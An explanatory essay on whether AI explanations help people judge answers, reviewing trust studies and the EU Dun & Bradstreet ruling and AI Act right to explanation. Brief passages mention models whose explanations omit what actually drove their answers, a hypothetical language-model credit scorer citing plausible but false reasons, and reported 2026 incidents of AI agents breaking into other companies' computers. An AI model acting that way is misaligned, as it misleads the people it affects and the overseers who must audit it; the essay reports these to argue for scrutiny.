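Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who had studied maths, physics and chemistry but would rarely be able to solve such problems, and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

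### Five ways to present the same answer

One problem asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* ÷ (1 + e^*x*) between −π/2 and π/2, which is the area under that curve. R1 chose the correct answer, π²/4 − 2, from four options. Participants saw one of the following, depending on their condition.

- *Answer only*: the problem and R1's choice.
- *Reasoning trace*: R1's raw working as well, which for this problem is long and keeps going back over its own steps.
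- *Summary*: a condensed trace of under 250 words by GPT-4o-mini, similar to what most commercial systems display.
- *Justification*: up to 250 words by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had R1's answer and an instruction to explain why it was correct.
- *Two-sided explanation*: up to 250 words by V3 on why the answer might be correct, and up to 250 on why it might not be.

V3 generated arguments against right answers as well as wrong ones. Its argument about the integral included a warning that a sign error in one step would lead to π²/4 + 2, another of the options. R1 hadn't made that error, but a reader who can't do the integral cannot tell.

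### What "false trust" measures

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

In this experiment, someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50 per cent, and someone who decides by tossing a coin has the same figure on average. False trust falls below 50 per cent only if people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

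False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. Palod and colleagues set the accuracy at 50 per cent so that people would have plenty of errors to catch. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, false trust among those who saw only the answer would fall from 47 to 9 per cent, even though they would be no better at spotting errors.

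### Did only the two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
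| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates for right answers, including 60.9 per cent with the answer only and 76.0 per cent with the trace.)

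With the trace, people accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only persuaded them, they would have accepted more of both. The justification comes closer to the paper's description because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but it also raised acceptance of right ones by 14. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer, contrary to the paper's claim that traces and justifications increased it compared with no explanation.

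The trace and the two-sided explanation led to almost the same accuracy in different ways. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected).

The average of the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected is ½ × (75.0 + 46.0) = 60.5 per cent for the trace and ½ × (67.7 + 53.1) = 60.4 per cent for the two-sided explanation. Compared with the two-sided explanation, the trace led people to accept about 7 more of every 100 right answers but reject about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong ones.

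Two-sided explanations are better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, but the trace is better when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time and people behaved as they did here, their judgements would be correct 69 per cent of the time with the trace and 65 per cent with two-sided explanations. They would do better by accepting every answer, which would make them correct 80 per cent of the time.

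### What 25 people per condition can show

These differences are small for an experiment of this size. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 7.3 points over the answer alone, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The gain was significant in a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems (p = 0.032). People also accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations, which is the main argument for them, but this reduction was significant only compared with the justification (p = 0.017), not with the answer alone (p = 0.156) or the trace (p = 0.139).

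Palod and colleagues ran twelve tests of this kind on people's judgements, each comparing the two-sided condition with another, and two gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. They never tested the trace against the answer alone. The trace led to the same accuracy as the two-sided explanation, so that test would probably have given a similar result to the one comparing the two-sided explanation with the answer alone.

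If two-sided explanations reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, an experiment would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. That would take about 180 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers.

Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and software drew the other four at random from a larger set. Palod and colleagues included the fixed problems so that differences in difficulty couldn't explain differences between conditions, but they report only the combined results for all eight.

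They also broke the results down by whether participants thought they could solve the problem. The experiment was about those who said they couldn't. In that group, the trace did best, with 58.9 per cent correct judgements and 43.9 per cent false trust, compared with 56.7 and 45.9 per cent for two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. The groups are too small to rank the two formats, but these results give no reason to prefer the two-sided one.

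The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that explanations of some kind probably help people a little with problems they can't solve, but that people still accept about half of the wrong answers.

### The explanation people found most helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the justifications, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided explanations, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the traces. The favourite was therefore a text by a model that hadn't produced the answer and had seen none of the working. The trace, the only text that R1 wrote on the way to its answer, came last. (Whether a trace is faithful is a separate matter, which the hint tests address.)

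People who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. The published percentages imply that people found the trace helpful for 62 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones. A muddled trace may therefore have been a weak sign that R1's answer was wrong, and a polished justification would remove that sign. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

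### The cost of checking

Few participants could have checked R1's working line by line, and those who could had little reason to. Solving an exam problem properly would raise the chance of a correct judgement from about 50 to 100 per cent. At 25 cents per correct judgement, that would earn a participant about 12.5 cents more per problem on average.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. On their account, people may follow bad advice because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, not because they are gullible, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier than doing the task.

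In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Solving a large maze means exploring many dead ends, but if the system draws its route, a person can follow the line and notice if it crosses a wall. In hard mazes, a drawn route reduced overreliance compared with just naming the exit. In easy mazes it made little difference, because people could solve those themselves almost as quickly. Raising the reward for a correct answer also reduced overreliance.

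A question about a reading passage is different. Suppose the passage describes a voyage and the question is why the captain turned back. The AI system answers "because of the storm" and quotes a sentence about the storm. The quotation may be accurate, but a later paragraph could say that the captain had sailed through worse and turned back because the crew refused to go on. To rule that out, the reader has to read the whole passage, which is the original task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this may be why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

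The exam problems are closer to the passage than to the maze, since following a page of calculus takes nearly the same skills as producing it. But there was a simpler way to check the integral. A graphing calculator shows that *x*² cos *x* never rises above 0.55 between −π/2 and π/2. Dividing by 1 + e^*x* lowers it, and the interval is 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than 0.55 × 3.14 = 1.73. That rules out the other three options, which are all above 4, and leaves R1's answer of about 0.47. Someone who had never learned to integrate could follow this and be certain of the answer, but none of the explanations that Palod and colleagues print for this problem mentions it.

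The account implies, discouragingly, that people will tend to check AI systems less as the systems improve, unless the stakes are high. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a complete check changes the outcome in only 5 cases out of 100, so it is worthwhile only if it takes very little effort.

### Planted errors in the reasoning

Some errors are also easier to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about everyday moral situations. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The reasoning was either left intact or altered to skip a critical step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the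 verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

This order fits the explanation that errors are harder to detect when checking for them takes more work. A reader can find a contradiction by reading the text and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To notice a missing step, the reader has to work out what the reasoning should have contained, which means doing the task. When Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same job, missing steps were again the hardest to detect. According to a language model's classification, they were also the most common flaw in the models' own reasoning, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent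 of the chains.

The figure for omissions may be somewhat low because a participant who noticed a gap could still reasonably answer that the reasoning contained no "factual or logical error". Some of the missing steps may also have seemed too obvious to state.

Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues call agreement the dominant influence on trust, but they don't claim that it made people less attentive. Finding an error could instead have reduced agreement, since someone who finds a contradiction has a reason to reject the verdict and distrust the system. The planted errors must account for some of the correlation between agreement and trust, because the researchers assigned them, and contradictions lowered both ratings.

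Participants who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, close to the 3.23 given for reasoning with no planted error. Those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99. Confident wording made errors harder to spot. Participants reported an error in 40.5 per cent of cases when the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt", and in 50.4 per cent when it used words like "might", though their trust differed little between the two.

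People can miss even a plain contradiction. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals answers to logic questions, some with a false conclusion attached to sound reasoning. Participants judged these flawed answers correctly about 54 per cent of the time when the text was medium-length, 25 per cent when it was short and 31 per cent when it was long. The study used only seven flawed answers across the three lengths, so the differences may reflect the questions rather than the length. Length may still have affected the exam experiment, where two-sided explanations could be twice as long as justifications.

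### Counter-explanations for people who trust too much

An argument against the AI's answer could make errors easier to find by directing readers to a weak point. But if a system supplies one for every answer, it also gives readers reasons to doubt correct answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving such counter-explanations only to people whose trust was high.

The participants were lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust affected how they treated the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was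 lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

When trust rose above 8, one group received a counter-explanation that GPT-4o had written in advance. In the case of a hoarse seven-year-old boy, the counter-explanation supported the diagnosis of acute laryngitis but added that pain around one tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. Across three experiments, one with doctors and two with lay people, counter-explanations reduced overreliance during these moments of high trust by 10 to 23 per cent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 per cent. The improvements were significant in all three experiments, though the paper does not make clear whether the figures are percentages or percentage points.

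Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less. With an overconfident AI, lay people who always saw them did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw them, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely. This is a reason to be cautious about attaching two-sided explanations to every answer. The exam experiment couldn't reveal this problem because it gave each person only eight problems to solve.

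Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a further experiment, making lay people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high, although the wait gave them no new information. The evidence is also thinner than the number of decisions suggests, because in most conditions fewer than ten people made enough relevant decisions at high or low trust for the researchers to calculate individual reliance rates.

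Srinivasan and Thomason then ran a study with 60 lay participants in which a small language model, Llama 3.1, replaced the simulated AI. The model answered each question ten times and gave its most common answer as advice. When a participant's trust was high, the system searched the ten attempts for one that reached the other answer and showed its reasoning as the counter-explanation. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4 per cent with this method and 56.4 per cent without it.

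This is a better source of counterarguments than asking a model to write one on demand. V3 could produce an objection to every exam answer, so the presence of an objection didn't help the reader judge whether the answer was right. Llama's objections appeared only when its ten attempts had produced different answers, which is some evidence that the answer is doubtful. There would still be no objection to a mistake that the model made all ten times.

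The method requires knowing how much a person trusts the system. Participants reported their trust after every question, which few real users would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer it from the interactions, but could not do so reliably. High trust isn't always a mistake, since a lay person may be right to rely on a system much more accurate than they are.

The same group of techniques can also increase compliance. When users' trust fell below 5, Srinivasan and Thomason had the system show arguments for its answer, and users rejected its good advice less often. They warn against using such methods to manipulate people. A company that wanted to sell a sponsored product could measure customers' trust in the same way, show doubtful customers the supporting arguments, and leave out the counter-explanations.

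## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A student or a radiologist can ignore an AI system's advice, but the people whom the advice is about usually have to live with the decision a company or public authority makes. European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that explanation must contain.

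### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-checking company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as too great a risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right to this information when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22(3) adds the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

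The phone operator had refused CK, while Dun & Bradstreet had only scored her. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. If a score is the average of four factors, a customer who knows that each counts for a quarter still doesn't know how many points her address earned. The information was also inconsistent with the refusal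 of the phone contract, because it showed that CK had very good credit.

The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert asked for the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

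The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Anyone with that list and the underlying data could test whether the explanation was faithful by applying the stated formula to other customers. If it didn't reproduce their scores, it wasn't the formula the company had used. The Vienna court feared that without a check like this, companies could give false information and make the right useless, so it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

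### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of "meaningful" in the GDPR. The word means useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and both intelligible and of some value in the English and German. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also relied on the purpose of the right, since people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

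Handing over only a complex formula or a description of every step in the process doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used, however complex the system is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, the company might say that she would have passed with the same income but an address in another district.

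The judges also addressed the conflict between CK's good score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she had a right to see that profile. In that case, the company also had to explain how it had obtained the result that counted against her and why it differed from the one it had told her about.

Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, so a judge could examine the expert's list of scores even if CK never saw it. The Court didn't say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself.

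### An explanation to argue with

CK needed an explanation to look for grounds to dispute her score, whereas a doctor reads an AI system's explanation to decide whether to follow its advice. Dun & Bradstreet might have had the wrong address for her, used a fact it had no right to, or applied a rule that works for most people but not for her. She would need different information to detect each of these problems. Even if the score was right, an accurate explanation would be useful, because she would learn from it that she had no case.

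A persuasive but wrong explanation would lead CK to drop a good objection, which is a different kind of harm from leading a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The company that writes the explanation is her opponent in the dispute, so it has a reason to make the refusal sound inevitable.

Giving a reason can still bind the company. If it says that CK's address lost her the contract and she proves that the address is wrong, it has to recalculate, though this only helps her if the address really affected the result.

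Unlike the participants in experiments, CK could also ask an institution to compel a better explanation. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, and a court can appoint an expert to say what is missing. The City of Vienna's refusal to enforce the first ruling shows that these powers are of little use when the institution accepts a poor explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

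The EU has since added a second right to an explanation, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, which the Act's Annex III lists by use. The law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that these uses include assessing creditworthiness.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Decisions based on a listed system's output, even if a person makes them |
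| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for processing the data | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
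| Usable in 2026 | Yes | No |

Under the GDPR, having a human make the final decision is supposed to protect people, but it can also take away their right to an explanation, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Anshu Ankolekar (2026) calls this a paradox in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*. Article 86 fills the gap by preserving the right even when a human makes the final decision.

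Ankolekar also reads the Act as giving patients a right to explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. That seems too broad, because Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and AI systems in medical devices are generally high-risk under Annex I instead. If an AI system analyses a patient's scan, the patient would often have no claim under Article 86.

Article 86 has formally been in force since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025) interpreted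 the postponement this way when it was still a proposal, and the final text postpones the same sections. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date.

Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of an unchanged system are also treated as old. So a credit agency could apparently keep an old scoring system outside Article 86 as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The GDPR has no such exemption for old systems, so it remains the stronger protection for someone in CK's position.

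### If a language model had refused her

Suppose a credit agency replaces its formula with a language model. The model reads an applicant's file, recommends refusing her, and writes that she has moved house often and has never held a phone contract. The explanation is short, cites her personal data and is easy to understand, but the real cause of the refusal was the district she lives in.

This text doesn't fulfil the duty, even though it has the required form. The Court requires the principles "actually applied", so an unfaithful explanation is a breach however well it reads, but the breach is hard to prove. In CK's case, the information contradicted the refusal, which gave her and the Vienna court a reason to doubt it. A language model that explains a refusal will normally produce reasons that fit the refusal, so this warning sign would be missing. In hint tests, models often fail to mention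 what changed their answers, so an authority shouldn't accept the text as evidence of its own accuracy.

The requirement to be concise and intelligible could even encourage this. An official can judge from the text whether an explanation is clear but not whether it is faithful, and language models write clear text easily. The model's full reasoning trace might be more informative, but it could be too long and detailed to meet the Court's standard, and a summary might leave out the district.

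The Court's suggestion about different results offers better protection, because an authority can test it without relying on the model's account. The authority could submit the applicant's file 100 times with her real district and 100 times with another. If the model refused her 80 times with the real district and 30 times with the other, her district affected the decisions, regardless of the model's explanation. The agency would have to keep the same version of the model and its instructions, since a later version might behave differently.

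Changing one fact at a time can still miss the cause. Suppose the model refuses everyone under 25 and everyone from one district, and the applicant is a 23-year-old who lives there. Changing only her age or only her district leaves the refusal in place, so a report on single changes would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. With ten facts in the file, there are ten single changes and 45 pairs. Running each variation 100 times takes 5,500 runs, which an authority with access to the model could do.

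If an agency can't find out why its model refused someone, a strict reading of the judgment implies that it can't lawfully leave such decisions to that model alone, because complexity is no excuse for failing to explain them. The agency might have to go back to a formula, which it could explain accurately.

### Should the law require explanations?

The best argument for a legal duty to explain decisions is that the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. Companies also have little incentive to reveal reasons that might help a customer challenge a decision. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more even after it had lost in court. A duty to give the real reasons makes misleading explanations unlawful and encourages companies to keep records and choose systems they can explain.

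Ankolekar supports the right but doubts that it will help many patients. In one example, an AI system gives a radiologist a heat map and an estimate that a lung nodule is 87 per cent likely to be cancer, but she can't tell her patient why the system produced that estimate. Ankolekar objects that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in a clinic. Too much technical detail can also make patients defer to their doctor instead of engaging with it.

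Ankolekar would therefore judge explanations by whether patients can use them. After talking to a doctor, a patient should know what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it performs badly and what the alternatives are. This is a sensible standard for someone choosing a treatment, but testing comprehension wouldn't be enough for someone contesting a decision. CK could have understood an explanation and still have been misled about why the company refused her.

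Another objection is that the language model's reasons may persuade the credit agency employee who reviews the complaint to uphold a wrong refusal, just as GPT-4o's arguments drew medical students towards wrong drugs. The employee could reduce this risk by examining the applicant's evidence before reading the model's reasons.

The duty also puts a heavy burden on individuals. More than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the Court's judgment, which only sent the case back to Vienna. The phone contract would have cost her €120 a year. Few people would pursue a claim for that long over so little money, and those who never suspect a mistake won't ask for an explanation.

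Regulators could instead test scoring systems on many applications. Testing would be a better way to discover that a system penalises a whole district, but it wouldn't reveal that a company had the wrong address for CK. People need individual explanations to find errors like this, so testing is a reason to rely less on explanations, but not to abolish the duty to provide them.

Both approaches require systems that outsiders can examine. *Suspicious Minds*, a *Lawfare* article by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), argues that AI systems undermine accountability if nobody can monitor them, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. The article starts from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other companies' computers. Investigators of such a break-in need to find out what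 the agents did and why, and a well-written account from the agents wouldn't be enough.

The argument also applies to credit decisions. The Court relies on an authority or judge to examine what the company wants to keep secret. An expert can recalculate the score if the secret is a formula. If it is a language model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, the expert can still test how the model responds to altered files but may not be able to say why it refused a particular person.

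The amended AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, strong powers of this kind. The Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and keep the relevant data, and it can fine them for misleading answers. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A credit agency that built its scoring system on another company's language model would normally answer to national authorities instead.

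Ankolekar cites research suggesting that transparency requirements can push developers towards simpler medical systems that diagnose less accurately. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis that nobody can fully explain, especially if a biopsy can confirm it. CK had no such check, because a customer who never gets the contract can't show that she would have paid the bills. The case for accepting a less accurate but explainable system is therefore stronger in credit scoring than in diagnosis.
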